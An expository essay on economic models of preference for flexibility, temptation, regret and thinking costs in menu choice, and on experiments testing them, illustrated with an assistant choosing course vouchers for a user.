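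Suppose the two levels of confidence are equally likely. The supplier offers a better chance of getting a large order filled, which helps the retailer only when demand is high. The retailer is indifferent between a 4-point increase in that chance if confidence is low and a 1-point increase if confidence is high. High demand must then be four times as likely when confidence is high as when it is low. The value of the large order cancels out because it is the same in both cases.

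Suppose a similar comparison shows that low demand is a quarter as likely when confidence is high as when it is low. Let p be the probability of high demand when confidence is low. When confidence is high, high demand has probability 4p and low demand has probability (1 − p)/4. These must add up to 1, so p = 0.2. The probability of high demand is therefore 0.2 when confidence is low and 0.8 when it is high.

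If confidence had nothing to do with demand, both ratios would be 1 and the equation would become p + (1 − p) = 1, which is true for any p. Sadowski proves that, if the probabilities of the circumstances are known, the probabilities of the tastes are unique exactly when the circumstances change the odds in as many independent ways as there are tastes. With ten possible tastes, this requires at least ten different circumstances. The equivalent condition on behaviour is that if adding menu A to menu B ever makes it better, there must be some circumstance in which the person is not indifferent between A and B.

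The main weakness of this method is its assumption that circumstances affect how likely a taste is but not how strong it is. Choices between contracts can't test this assumption, because any ranking that fits a model where circumstances affect both also fits one where they affect only likelihood. For example, a job offer in Lisbon may make a user both more likely to want to learn Portuguese and more eager to learn it if they do, but the method would attribute the whole change to likelihood.

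Other theorists learn more from different kinds of choices. *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* (Krishna and Sadowski, 2012) identifies beliefs about future tastes from decisions that involve trade-offs over time, such as how much to save. *Subjective states* (Epstein and Seo, 2009) derives a uniqueness result from choices between random menus.

### Checking plans against later choices

An assistant may also be able to observe the user's later choices. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, combine a person's ranking of menus with how often they later choose each option. The frequencies show how likely each taste is, and the menu ranking gives the product of likelihood and strength, so dividing that product by the likelihood gives the strength. If Portuguese adds 0.9 to the value of the voucher and the user takes it one month in ten, it is worth 0.9/0.1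 = 9 when they want it, but if they take it every other month, it is worth 0.9/0.5 = 1.8.

The division works only if the user correctly foresaw their own choices. Ahn and Sarver give two conditions for this:

- If adding an option makes a menu strictly better, the person sometimes chooses that option from the larger menu.
- If the person sometimes chooses an added option, and not just to break a tie, then adding it made the menu strictly better.

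Small changes to the option and the rest of the menu can reveal ties. If the person still sometimes chooses the option after every small enough change, they have a real preference for it. When both conditions hold, a single set of tastes explains both the menu ranking and the later choices. The probabilities of those tastes are then unique, and the utilities are unique except for their common scale and the zero point for each taste.

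The second condition fails when someone overlooks a taste. Suppose a user sees no point in adding pottery to a voucher for Portuguese and statistics, but takes pottery one month in five when the voucher includes it. The assistant can infer that the overlooked taste has a probability of 0.2. It can't tell how much pottery is worth to the user in those months, because the user didn't have that taste in mind when comparing vouchers. But it has a reason to keep pottery available next time, even if the user didn't ask for it.

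The menu ranking alone cannot show this. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini took no position on whether people really foresee the tastes in the formula. Later choices can settle that question, but only after the overlooked want has appeared. The user may notice the want too and start to value pottery, so their ranking of menus may change while the assistant is still collecting data. Ahn and Sarver acknowledge this problem and think it affects any model that tries to infer unforeseen possibilities from choices.

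The first condition fails when someone pays for options they never use. Ahn and Sarver suggest that this person may value freedom of choice for its own sake. Over a short period, however, someone with a rare but important want would behave the same way. A user who has a 1% chance each month of needing Portuguese will probably go five years without needing it.

### How much people expect to learn

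Sometimes a user knows what they care about but expects to learn more before choosing. *A Theory of Subjective Learning* (Dillenberger, Lleras and colleagues, 2014) shows how menu choices can reveal how much someone expects to learn.

The example has two possible states of the world and three options. One bet pays 1 in the first state and nothing in the second, the other bet pays the reverse, and a safe option pays 0.75 in both. Suppose the states are equally likely and the person has a 0.4 chance of learning the true state before choosing. The menu with all three options is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.85. The safe option alone is worth 0.75, and a menu of only the two bets is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

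So someone with the safe option who would pay to add the bets thinks that useful news might arrive, and someone with the bets who would pay to add the safe option thinks it might not. The model can recover the probability of news, 0.4, because it measures payoffs in utility and assumes that a payoff is worth the same whatever the person learns. It has no counterpart to a future want that could affect the choice either because it is likely or because it is strong.

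Dillenberger and colleagues say that one person has more preference for flexibility than another if the first finds a menu at least as good as a single option with a certain outcome whenever the second does. They prove that this holds exactly when the first person expects to be better informed, in the sense defined by the statistician David Blackwell. Both people must start with the same beliefs, and the better-informed person expects those beliefs to move further. For instance, suppose two people both think an event has a probability of 0.5. If one expects to revise that to either 0.1 or 0.9, and the other to either 0.3 or 0.7, the first expects to be better informed.

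*Subjective Learning* (Dillenberger and Sadowski, 2012) gives the example of a renter who can buy a condominium now or pay another month's rent and learn more about the area first. If two renters value the condominium equally today, the one who expects to be better informed will pay at least as much to wait.

Expecting to learn more can make some extra options less valuable, as in this example adapted from Dillenberger and Sadowski with rounder numbers. One option pays 24 in the first of two equally likely states and 6 in the second, and another pays the reverse. Someone who is certain to learn the state before choosing will get 24 and has no use for a safe option that pays 16. Someone who will learn nothing expects only 15 from either risky option, so the safe one is worth having. An assistant might therefore keep specialized courses open for a user who is about to find out what they need,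 and a good general course for a user who isn't.

Blackwell's comparison doesn't work for people who start with different beliefs. For them, Dillenberger and colleagues use a model in which the true state completely determines what each person will learn. Each person's information divides the possible states into groups, and the person learns which group contains the true state. One person expects to learn more than another if the first person's groups subdivide the second's.

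Menu choices can also show whether one person expects to learn at least as much as another. The test uses what the paper calls perfect insurance, a single option that yields, in every state, as much as the best item on the menu for that state. Someone who expects to learn enough to pick the best item every time is indifferent between the menu and its perfect insurance. If two people consider the same states possible, the first expects to learn at least as much as the second exactly when the first is indifferent for every menu where the second is.

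### What an assistant would have to observe

To fit the richest of these models to a user, an assistant would need the user's ranking of menus, including menus of lotteries. It would also need repeated choices from those menus, or a record of how the ranking changes with circumstances. To separate new tastes from new information, it would have to know which facts the user had learned before each choice.

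Learning the menu ranking alone could take many questions, even without lotteries. Ten courses make 1,023 menus, which form 522,753 pairs. In 57,002 of those pairs, one menu contains the other, so the assistant can infer from Kreps's first axiom that the larger menu is at least as good. If the user is consistent, it can also work out many of the other answers. But in the worst case it would still have to ask more than 6,000 yes-or-no questions to recover the whole ranking, because fewer answers can't distinguish all the rankings that Kreps's axioms allow.

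Repeated choices take time as well. If a want has a 10% chance of arising each month, there is a 28% chance that it won't arise in a year. The user's tastes might also change during that year, and then the frequencies would mix old tastes with new ones.

An assistant could ask far fewer questions if it assumed that the user has only a few possible tastes. With three tastes and ten courses, the additive formula contains 30 products of probability and utility. Choosing a zero point for each taste and a common scale fixes four of them, which leaves 26 to estimate. The assistant could estimate these roughly from a modest number of questions about vouchers, if some of the questions involved lotteries. But a taste that the user has overlooked won't affect their answers, however many questions the assistant asks.

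## Why a smaller menu can be better

Kreps's first axiom, that extra options never make a menu worse, assumes that people can ignore the ones they don't want. But an option can affect people even if they don't choose it. Resisting it can take effort, they may later wish they had chosen it, and reading about it takes time.

### Temptation

In *Temptation and Self-Control*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) describe someone who plans in the morning to eat a vegetarian lunch but expects to crave a hamburger by midday. In the morning, they would rather book a restaurant that serves only the vegetarian dish than one that serves both. If the hamburger is on the menu, they may order it, or they may resist and still be worse off because of the effort.

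The model gives each dish two utilities. The first, u, is what the dish is worth to the person in the morning, and the second, v, is how tempting it is at lunchtime. A menu is worth

V(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y), where x and y range over the dishes in A

At lunch, the person picks the dish with the highest u + v. If that dish is also the most tempting, the v terms cancel and the menu is worth the dish's u. Otherwise, the menu is worth less than the chosen dish's u. The difference is the *cost of self-control*, which is the v of the most tempting dish minus the v of the chosen dish.

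Suppose u is 10 for the vegetarian dish and 4 for the hamburger, while v is 1 for the vegetarian dish and 5 for the hamburger. With both on the menu, the person eats the vegetarian dish because its u + v is higher, at 11 compared with 9. Resisting the hamburger lowers the menu's value by 5 − 1 = 4, so the menu is worth 6. The vegetarian restaurant is worth 10, although the person eats the same lunch there. If the hamburger's v rises to 8, resisting it would lower the menu's value by 7, which is more than the 6 in u the person would gain by choosing the vegetarian dish. They eat the hamburger, and the menu is worth only 4.

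Gul and Pesendorfer prove that a ranking fits this formula exactly when it is consistent, continuous, satisfies independence and also meets a condition they call *set betweenness*:

If A ≽ B, then A ≽ A ∪ B ≽ B.

The condition follows from assuming that an unchosen dish can't help and that only the most tempting dish on a menu does harm. Suppose the person would choose a dish from A when offered the combined menu, and the most tempting dish is on B. Menu A includes the same choice with no more temptation, so it is at least as good as the combined menu. The combined menu is no more tempting than B and offers more to choose from, so it is at least as good as B.

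Set betweenness also rules out the preference for flexibility that Kreps set out to explain, because it implies that a combined menu is never better than the better of its two parts. A diner who prefers {steak, fish} to either dish alone violates it. The model assumes that people know exactly what they will want and what will tempt them, but someone choosing an autumn course rarely does.

Set betweenness can fail even when temptation is the only problem. *Representing preferences with a unique subjective state space* gives the example of two menus, one with a healthy snack and a sweet one, the other with the same healthy snack and a salty one. If the healthy snack is worth 10 and resisting each of the others subtracts 3, each pair is worth 7. If the reductions add up, a menu of all three snacks is worth 4, less than either pair. In *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini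 (2009) argue that set betweenness is too restrictive as an account of temptation.

### Regret

An extra option can also lower a menu's value because the diner may regret the choice after the meal. *Anticipating Regret* (Sarver, 2008) models a diner who expects to feel bad on discovering that another dish would have been better. In this example, the diner is equally likely to have either of two tastes. Beef is worth 4 under the first taste and 2 under the second, while chicken is worth 1 and 4. A restaurant that serves only beef is therefore worth 3, and one that serves only chicken is worth 2.5.

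The value of a restaurant that serves both depends on when the diner finds out what they want. Kreps's diner finds out before ordering and gets a meal worth 4 under either taste. Sarver's diner orders first. If they choose dish x from menu A and their taste turns out to be s, their regret is

K × [max U(y, s) − U(x, s)], where y ranges over the dishes in A

and K is the strength of regret. Ordering beef brings regret of 2K half the time, so it is worth 3 − K on average. Ordering chicken brings regret of 3K half the time, so it is worth 2.5 − 1.5K. The diner orders beef, and the menu is worth 3 − K. Adding chicken to the beef menu is therefore worth 1 to Kreps's diner and costs Sarver's diner K, although the dishes and the tastes are the same.

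If K is greater than 0.5, a restaurant that serves both dishes is worse than one that serves only one of them, whichever it is, which violates set betweenness. Sarver points out that this would be odd if the only harm came from the effort of resisting, because someone who gives in makes no effort and gets the tempting dish. It is less odd if giving in also brings guilt.

With E for the average over possible tastes, the value of a menu is

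V(A) = (1 + K) × max E[U(x, s)] − K × E[max U(x, s)]

The last average is what the menu would be worth to someone who knew their taste before ordering. In Kreps's model that is the whole value of the menu, but here a higher average makes the menu worse. Adding a dish that looks no better in advance than one already on the menu leaves the first term unchanged and can only raise the second. Such an addition therefore never improves a menu, which is Sarver's main axiom, *dominance*.

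A diner who books the beef restaurant and then wants chicken may also regret the booking, and Sarver shows that the model can allow for this. If regret over the booking has strength K₀ and regret over the order has strength K₁, we can infer only K₁/(1 + K₀) from the choice of restaurant. Someone for whom both are 1 chooses the same restaurant as someone who regrets only the order, with strength 0.5. The strength of regret is also hard to separate from uncertainty, because a diner who is nearly sure of their taste but regrets mistakes bitterly can rank menus the same way as one who is less sure and regrets them mildly.

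Regret is just as hard to tell apart from temptation. Sarver considers a version of the regret model in which the strength of regret depends on the taste. A ranking of menus fits this version exactly when it fits a formula from Dekel and colleagues that subtracts a separate penalty for each of several simultaneous temptations. The two formulas also predict the same orders, so seeing what the diner orders wouldn't show whether regret or temptation explains the ranking. An assistant would need other evidence, such as the user's own explanation.

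*Choice overload and asymmetric regret* (Buturak and Evren, 2017) uses the same calculation of regret to explain why people might choose a default more often when they have more options. In its model, people expect to regret an ordinary choice that turns out badly but not the default.

### The cost of thinking

Long menus are tiring to read, which seems an obvious reason to prefer short ones. But a cost of thinking does not by itself make extra options harmful. Ergin and Sarver (2010), in *A Unique Costly Contemplation Representation*, let a person decide how much to think before choosing:

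V(A) = max over G of (E[utility of the best choice given what G reveals] − cost of G)

G is a way of thinking about one's tastes, and one option is not to think at all. The earlier diner is equally likely to want steak or fish, and values the dish they want at 10 and the other at 4. If the effort of working out which one they want reduces the value of the meal by 2, a restaurant that serves both is worth 8. If it reduces the value by 4, thinking would leave them with only 6, so they order either dish without thinking and get 7 on average. A one-dish restaurant is also worth 7, so adding the second dish does no harm, however much effort thinking takes. Ergin and Sarver therefore keep Kreps's first axiom.

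The effort of thinking does affect when people want to decide. In Ergin and Sarver's example, a coin toss will send someone to a seafood restaurant or a steak restaurant, each with two dishes. Suppose each pair of dishes has the values above and thinking about a pair takes effort worth 2. If the coin lands first, the diner thinks only about the relevant pair and gets 8. If they must choose a dish for each restaurant before the toss, thinking about a pair gains them 3 only half the time. That average gain of 1.5 is less than the effort of 2, so they think about neither pair and get 7.

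Ergin and Sarver call this *aversion to contingent planning*. It violates the independence axiom, which implies that the timing of the coin toss doesn't matter. It is also a reason for an assistant not to ask its user in August what they would want in each of several situations that may never arise.

People can ignore unhelpful options in the same way when they are learning about the world. *Posterior-Separable Costs and Menu Preferences* (De Oliveira and Mensch, 2026) studies a person who can gather information at a cost before choosing. A *posterior-separable* cost assigns a number to each belief the person might end up with and averages those numbers, weighted by how likely each belief is.

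Suppose someone wins 1 for correctly guessing which of two equally likely states is true, and reaching a confidence of q costs 2(q − 0.5)². The best plan is to stop at a confidence of 0.75, which costs 0.125 and leaves an expected 0.625. Adding a safe option that pays 0.6 changes nothing. Adding one that pays 0.7 makes the person better off, because they can take it and skip the research. No safe option can make them worse off. De Oliveira and Mensch state the general point as "flexibility is never harmful".

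For extra options to do harm, people must be unable to avoid the cost by ignoring them. Ortoleva (2013), in *The price of flexibility*, attaches the cost to the menu itself:

V(A) = Σₛ p(s) max U(x, s) − C(A)

C(A) is the thinking cost the person expects from menu A, and it is zero when the menu has only one option. *The Price of Flexibility* (Ortoleva, 2008), an earlier version of the paper, gives an example with three phone companies. The first offers three calling plans, the second offers those and three more, and the third offers all six among a total of 40. A buyer may like the second company best. For example, if the three selections are worth 10, 13 and 15 before subtracting thinking costs of 1, 2 and 8, the companies are worth 9, 11 and 7.

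A buyer who has already seen the list of six plans could look for those six at the third company and ignore the rest. Ortoleva's formula does not allow for this, so it suits cases where finding a good shortlist takes a lot of work, or where people feel they have to compare everything. The 2008 version separates the effort of searching a list, which grows with its length, from the effort of working out one's tastes. An assistant can take over much of the searching by showing a shortlist while keeping the other plans available.

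### Judged with hindsight

Some people learn a lot before choosing and still have reason to avoid extra options. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Scrutiny and Conservatism*, consider a physician who chooses a treatment using a diagnostic report and clinical judgement that others can't fully check. Once the patient's condition is clear, someone may ask why the physician didn't choose the treatment that turned out to be best. The physician's penalty from this scrutiny is K times the gap between the result of the chosen treatment and the best result that any available treatment would have given. The scrutiny can come from an outside reviewer or from the physician's own regret.

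In their example, patients are equally likely to be of two types, and the treatments have these values:

| Treatment | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 10 | 1 |
| Standard | 5 | 6 |
| Experimental | 14 | −2.5 |

A favourable report raises the probability of type 1 to 0.6 and an unfavourable one lowers it to 0.4; the two reports are equally likely. With only the first two treatments on the menu, the physician uses the established one after a favourable report, for an average of 6.4, and the standard one after an unfavourable report, for an average of 5.6. The overall average is 6. Perfect hindsight would have given 10 or 6, an average of 8, which is 2 more, so the menu is worth 6 − 2K.

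The experimental treatment averages 7.4 after a favourable report, which raises the overall average to 6.5. But it also raises the hindsight average to 10, so the longer menu is worth 6.5 − 3.5K. If K is greater than 1/3, the physician would prefer not to have the experimental treatment available, even though patients would do better on average with it.

Other additions are safe. Suppose a compromise treatment is worth 5.9 to either type of patient. In hindsight, either the established or the standard treatment would always have been better, so adding the compromise gives a reviewer no new grounds for criticism. But after an unfavourable report, the compromise is better than the standard treatment, which is then worth 5.6. Adding it to the first two treatments raises the average to 6.15 and leaves the hindsight average at 8, so the menu is worth 6.15 − 1.85K, which is an improvement for any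 K.

Cheung and Wang make this their main axiom, *conservatism*. If, in every state of the world, some option already on the menu does at least as well as the new one, then adding the new one never makes the menu worse. Adding a treatment that would sometimes have been best in hindsight may make the menu worse.

The hindsight average is the same whichever treatment the physician picks, so scrutiny affects which treatments they want available but not which one they use. Menu choices alone give only a minimum for K and for how much the physician learns before choosing. How often the physician later picks each treatment shows how much they learn, and the menu ranking then determines K, provided they sometimes prefer a smaller menu. For example, suppose the later choices show that the report moves the probability of type 1 to 0.6 or 0.4. If the physician is indifferent to adding the experimental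 treatment, then 6.5 − 3.5K = 6 − 2K, so K is 1/3. Ahn and Sarver also combined menu choices with later choices, but only for people who never mind having more options.

### Tastes that count against a menu

The formulas for temptation, regret and scrutiny are all special cases of the additive formula for menus of lotteries, which allows negative weights. Gul and Pesendorfer's formula gives the taste u + v a weight of 1 and the taste v a weight of −1. In the lunch example, adding the hamburger raises the highest v on the menu from 1 to 5, which lowers the menu's value by 4. In Sarver's formula, the weight is positive on the diner's average taste and negative on each taste they might turn out to have. Cheung and Wang's formula uses beliefs in place of tastes and puts the negative weights on being certain of the patient's type.

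Lotteries are needed to find out which tastes have negative weights. *Representing preferences with a unique subjective state space* gives an example in which two lists of tastes fit the same ranking of ordinary menus. One taste is on both lists, with a weight of 2 on one and −1 on the other. Within each list, its sign is the same in every additive formula that fits the ranking. With menus of lotteries, the signs are unique. An assistant that asked only about vouchers for definite courses might therefore be unable to tell whether its user wants to satisfy a possible future taste or restrain it.

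We can know that a taste has a negative weight without knowing why. It may be a craving the user hopes to resist, or a perfectly good taste that will make them regret their choice.

### Which self to obey

Suppose a user asks an assistant in August to book a fixed place on a statistics course instead of a voucher that would let them switch to pottery in October. In August, they value statistics at 10 and pottery at 4, but they expect to switch if they can. The fixed place is therefore worth 10 to them and the voucher 4.

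The user's August ranking of menus can be the same whether or not the fixed place is a wise commitment. It is wise if they always lose heart in October and are glad by January to have kept going. But if they realize in October that they only chose statistics to please their employer, their August self is overruling a later one that knows better.

Gul and Pesendorfer treat the user as one person with stable preferences who suffers from temptation, so removing pottery makes the user better off. They contrast this with Robert Strotz's 1955 model, which treats the user in August and the user in October as separate selves with different preferences. In that model, removing an option is a clear improvement only if every self gains, and removing pottery makes the October self worse off. If the user always gives in to temptation, both models predict the same behaviour, so the assistant can't choose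 between them from the user's bookings.

The models do differ if the user can resist pottery. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, someone who would choose statistics from either menu may still prefer the one without pottery, because resisting it takes effort. In Strotz's model, they would prefer the smaller menu only if removing pottery changed what they chose. But evidence that resisting pottery takes effort doesn't show that statistics is the better course for them.

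The assistant also cannot weigh the August self's gain of 6 against the October self's loss. When temptation always wins, Gul and Pesendorfer's theorem fixes u and v only up to separate scales, so the same choices are consistent with a loss of 7 or 700. If the user sometimes resists, u and v share a scale, but v then measures the effort of resisting pottery, which may differ greatly from how much good pottery would do them.

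The formula values menus by u because u comes from the user's August choices between fixed places on single courses. If the assistant asked the same questions in October, it might get a different u. The date of the questions therefore determines whether the user's August or October ranking counts, and nothing in the formula shows that August is the right date.

This problem is less serious when the user wants a short menu because long ones are tiring, since the assistant can show a few courses and keep the others available on request. A shortlist may not be enough to guard against temptation, because the user can ask for the rest. If they ask in October to switch to pottery, an assistant that follows their August ranking will refuse even if they have good reasons, while one that always follows their October ranking will let them switch, so the commitment they asked for in August has no effect.

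## What experiments show about how people value open options

In Kreps's model, a diner will pay to add a dish to the menu, while in Gul and Pesendorfer's, a diner may pay to have it removed. A diner who already knows what they want will do neither. Experimenters who offered people real menus have found all three patterns, in proportions that depend heavily on the task.

### Who pays for a larger menu

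In *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice: an Experimental Analysis*, Dean and McNeill (2014) hired people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to add pairs of three-digit numbers. A low contract paid $0.20 for 20 sums and a high contract paid $0.40 for 50. A flexible contract offered both targets, so workers could wait until they were working to decide how many sums to do. Each worker did one session of up to 15 minutes under each contract, then answered questions that determined the contract for a final session.

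In each question, workers chose between two contracts, with a small bonus attached to one or the other. A worker who chose the flexible contract even when the alternative paid an extra cent must have strictly preferred the flexible one. Of the 124 workers who passed checks for careless answers, 35% would pay for the flexible contract over each of the other two, which nobody should do if a menu is worth only as much as its best item. When the low target varied between 5 and 20 sums, 48% did so at least once. Only 6% preferred a contract with a single target to the flexible one.

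The checks removed 115 of the 239 workers. About half of those removed appeared to want flexibility, compared with 35% of those who remained, and including everyone would have raised the share to 43%. Careless answers may therefore be mistaken for a preference for flexibility.

Deciding later was about as popular in Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, at least until it had a price. For 45 minutes, 120 participants at New York University watched a number that changed every second. They earned $2 for each of five surprise prompts at which they could report it correctly. Beforehand, each had written down a strange event from their own life, and an assistant had picked out the most entertaining story. Participants then ranked three menus:

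- work with no access to the story
- read the story and give up the pay for one of the five prompts
- decide during the task whether to read it

About a third of participants ranked deciding later as their top choice. Toussaert then asked what they would give up, in money or in extra minutes of work, to get a higher-ranked menu instead of a lower-ranked one. The share who wanted flexibility fell by about half when only preferences that people would give something up for were counted.

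Le Lec and Tarroux (2020), in *On Attitudes to Choice*, found that most people valued a menu of options at less than the best option alone. The 72 participants, nearly all students in Rennes, put a euro value on every possible menu made from four websites, those of three television channels and the newspaper *Le Monde*. Participants who got a menu picked one site from it and could use only that site for half an hour. Those who took money instead spent the half hour in front of a blank screen.

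Participants valued the average menu at €2.20, about €0.45 less than their favourite site on it. Other ways of estimating the favourite's value gave a gap of €0.26 to €0.33. By this measure, about half the participants disliked having a choice, while 25–30% liked it.

The results may differ partly because the participants in Rennes had little uncertainty about what they would want. They knew the websites and would be using one within the hour. In all 16 cases where a participant went on to choose from a menu of two or more sites, they took the site they had valued most. If tastes don't change between valuing a menu and choosing from it, Kreps's model gives no reason to pay for extra sites. Le Lec and Tarroux acknowledge that a longer delay might have produced a preference for flexibility. The workers doing sums also chose soon afterwards, but they had already done three sessions of arithmetic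 and may not have known how much more they could face.

*Attitudes toward choice with incomplete preferences* (2022) reports an experiment in which people's attitudes to having a choice varied from menu to menu, depending on their preferences over the options. So an assistant that learns that its user likes having a choice of restaurants can't assume they also want a choice of pension plans.

### Whether people use the options they pay for

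The workers doing sums broadly met Ahn and Sarver's condition that people sometimes choose the options they pay for. Under the flexible contract, 37% of those who would pay to add the low target to the high one stopped at 20 sums, compared with 9% of the others. Of those who would pay to add the high target to the low one, 77% reached 50 sums, compared with 42% of the others.

The link also holds in reverse. Among workers who stopped at 20 sums, 83% would pay to have that target available, or 96% excluding those who were indifferent between all the contracts.

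This is good evidence that people pay more for options they are likely to use. It is weaker evidence that their tastes vary, because Dean and McNeill saw each worker choose only once under the flexible contract. Among workers who would pay for both targets, 28% did 20 sums and 65% did 50. Those figures could come from people who each feel energetic on some days and lazy on others, or from a group in which some people always do 20 and others always do 50. People who always do the same number have no use for the other target, so they would need another reason to pay for it, such as liking to have a choice. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether people who pay for larger menus vary more in their choices than people who don't.

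Workers did the sums under the flexible contract before anyone asked what they would pay for it. A worker who had just given up after 20 sums may therefore have wanted the low target because they remembered needing it. In that case, the worker had sensibly learned about their own tastes from experience, but had not correctly forecast them.

In another experiment, Dean and McNeill created the uncertainty themselves. The high target was 30 sums, 70 sums or an even chance of either, which was settled after workers picked a contract but before they started work. Of the 61 workers who passed the checks, 41% would pay for flexibility when the target was uncertain, compared with 23% when it was 30 and 16% when it was 70. So uncertainty made more people willing to pay for options, but it was uncertainty about the job rather than about their own tastes. Someone who would always do 30 sums for $0.40,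 and would never do 70, has stable tastes but still wants the flexible contract until they know the target, like the government waiting for news about the valley's plants.

Worry about running out of time seems unlikely to explain much of why workers wanted the low target. There were only 13 sessions out of 248 in which a worker used more than 85% of the time without finishing the 50 sums on offer. Workers who had at some point been too slow to finish were, if anything, less likely to want flexibility (17% against 39%), though there were few of them and the difference could be due to chance.

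Toussaert's experiment shows a looser connection between wanting an option and using it. Of the participants whose first choice was to decide later whether to read the story, 33 got to decide. Ten of them had predicted that someone with the same ranking would read it, but only five of the 33 (15%) did, slightly below the 18% among everyone who had the choice. Their comments suggest mixed motives. One was "undecided" and wanted to leave the decision until later, which fits Kreps's model reasonably well. Another wanted "some choice and effect on which menu I would receive", which sounds more like a wish to have a say.

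Repeated choices would help, but people's answers can vary even when their tastes seem not to have changed. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) told people that questions would repeat, then asked them the same ones several times in a row. A large majority still gave varying answers, and it is hard to believe that their tastes changed between one question and the next.

In a newer experiment, Adeney (2026) studied why people choose a mixture of two lotteries over either one alone. Under expected utility theory, they should never strictly prefer the mixture. Adeney tested whether they really like mixtures, have definite preferences but express them with noise, or are unsure what they prefer. Less than 15% of observations fit a real liking for mixtures, while about 75% fit stochastic choice, meaning choice with a random element.

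This is a problem for an assistant that estimates how likely a taste is from how often the user acts on it. The user who saw no point in adding pottery to a voucher but chose it one month in five may have overlooked a taste for it, or may click somewhat at random. The frequencies alone can't distinguish these explanations. Whether the user attends the class and wants to go back would be more informative.

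### Why people turn options down

In Toussaert's experiment, 36% of participants preferred having no access to the story over deciding later whether to read it, and preferred deciding later over reading it. This was the most common ranking, and Gul and Pesendorfer's model predicts it for someone who expects to resist temptation but would rather not have to. The share falls to 23% if we count only preferences that people backed with money or time.

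Because Toussaert gave many participants the flexible menu whatever their ranking, 27 people with this ranking were still offered the story. Only one read it. The others had apparently been right to think they would resist, so fear of giving in doesn't explain why they wanted the story removed. Curiosity explains it better. Among people with this ranking, those with at least some interest in the story would pay an average of $0.20 to remove it, while the rest would pay $0.07.

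Resisting the story may also have reduced their concentration somewhat. Of the participants who could read the story, 32% answered all five prompts correctly, compared with 52% of those who couldn't. The experiment was too small to measure such a difference well, and the evidence is weaker after adjusting for the fact that people who didn't want access were more likely not to have it.

In Rennes, adding even the highbrow channel Arte lowered the value of a menu, which temptation explains poorly. Regret doesn't fit the results either, because participants valued a menu more highly when the other sites on it were good, and passing up a good site gives a person more to regret than passing up a poor one.

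Le Lec and Tarroux have two remaining explanations. People may fear choosing badly when the time comes, or they may judge a menu by a rough average of its options. The 16 people who all chose their favourite site give some reason to doubt the first explanation, but they are too few to settle the question. The second explanation fits the finding that people usually valued a menu below its best site but above the average of its sites.

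Comparing a menu with its best item can also mislead, because random error makes the highest answer too high on average. Suppose two sites are each worth exactly €2 to someone whose answers are randomly €0.50 too high or too low. The higher of the two answers will be €2.50 three times out of four and €1.50 otherwise, for an average of €2.25. The person's answers for the menu will average €2, so they will seem willing to pay €0.25 to avoid choosing when they don't mind it.

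Le Lec and Tarroux tried several corrections for this problem, including one for the gap between each person's two valuations of the same site. Participants still valued longer menus less. In another comparison, adding a less-preferred site to a menu lowered its value by about €0.10, although noise should bias that result in the opposite direction. The dislike of choice therefore looks real, but the €0.45 estimate is probably too high.

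If people do judge menus by a rough average, an assistant that offers a voucher padded with weak courses could misread the user's response. The user might refuse to pay extra for the voucher because the list looks poor, even though they could ignore the weak courses and are unsure which of the good ones they will want.

### Options people keep because they might disappear

People may also give up money to keep an option they have little use for, simply because they are about to lose it. Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, tested this with a computer game in which 157 players had 100 clicks each to spend in three rooms. Clicks paid about 3 cents on average in every room, but players had to discover this themselves. Moving to another room used up a click and paid nothing.

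For some players, the doors to the other rooms shrank with every click and vanished for good after 15 clicks without a visit. These players changed rooms 16.7 times on average, compared with 7.5 times for players whose doors stayed open. Compared with staying in one room throughout, the players with vanishing doors gave up 14% of their possible earnings, and the other players gave up 8%.

Some of this may have been sensible, because a player who doesn't know what the rooms pay has reason to keep them available. But that reason weakens near the end of the game, when there is little time left to use what they learn. In the last ten clicks, players with shrinking doors still changed rooms 1.27 times, compared with 0.75 for the others.

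A second experiment, with 105 players, replicated the result and varied what players knew. Some got a full practice round, and others learned in advance that all the rooms paid the same on average. Players with this knowledge moved less, but they still moved more when doors were shrinking than when they were not. With fewer than 20 players in each condition on average, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate reduction in the effect.

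Shin and Ariely considered two reasons why people might value an option more than what it is likely to bring them. People may enjoy having the freedom to choose, or they may hate to lose an option they already have. For the first reason, Shin and Ariely cite Brehm (1956) and Gilbert and Ebert (2002). Their last experiment varied whether players could bring back a door that had vanished, and they take its results as initial evidence for aversion to loss over a desire for flexibility.

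The two explanations call for different behaviour from an assistant. A user who enjoys freedom of choice benefits from the voucher for as long as they hold it. A user who reacts to loss may pay a lot for a voucher because the offer ends tonight, even though their tastes are no less certain than before. They would have paid little for the same voucher if it had been on sale all summer.

### Choosing from long lists

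Research on *choice overload* examines what happens when people have to choose from a large set, not how much they would pay for the set beforehand. Iyengar and Lepper's *When choice is demotivating* (2000) is an early and influential example. Such studies have found that people with many options sometimes put off choosing or are less satisfied with what they chose.

Researchers still disagree about how general this is. Scheibehenne and colleagues (2010) and Chernev and colleagues (2015) each pooled the results of many studies. Le Lec, Lumeau and Tarroux (2019) note in *Preferences change under choice overload* that the two analyses "come to rather opposite conclusions". An assistant therefore shouldn't assume it knows whether a long list will put its user off.

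Le Lec, Lumeau and Tarroux studied whether a long list also changes what people pick. Participants ranked either four or eight websites, knowing they would spend time using one. The mix of familiar and unfamiliar sites was about the same for both lists, but people favoured the familiar ones more often when there were eight. This happened whether they could look up a lot of information about the sites, a little or none, so the amount of reading doesn't seem to be the cause.

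This could defeat part of the voucher's purpose, because a user faced with a catalogue of 200 courses may go back to the subject they took last year. If an assistant then records a strong taste for that subject, it has partly measured the effect of the catalogue's length. The assistant could test for this by showing the same user a few courses at a time, including an unfamiliar one.

### What a payment for options is evidence of

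Willingness to pay for a larger menu is fairly good evidence that a person thinks they might use what it adds. Among the workers doing sums, those who would pay for the low target were about four times as likely to have used it as those who wouldn't. Willingness to pay is much weaker evidence that a person is uncertain about their own tastes, because people may also pay when they lack a fact, want to have a say, face a deadline or answer carelessly. Refusing to pay is no better evidence that a person is certain, since they may be just as unsure but put off by a temptation or by weak items on the menu.

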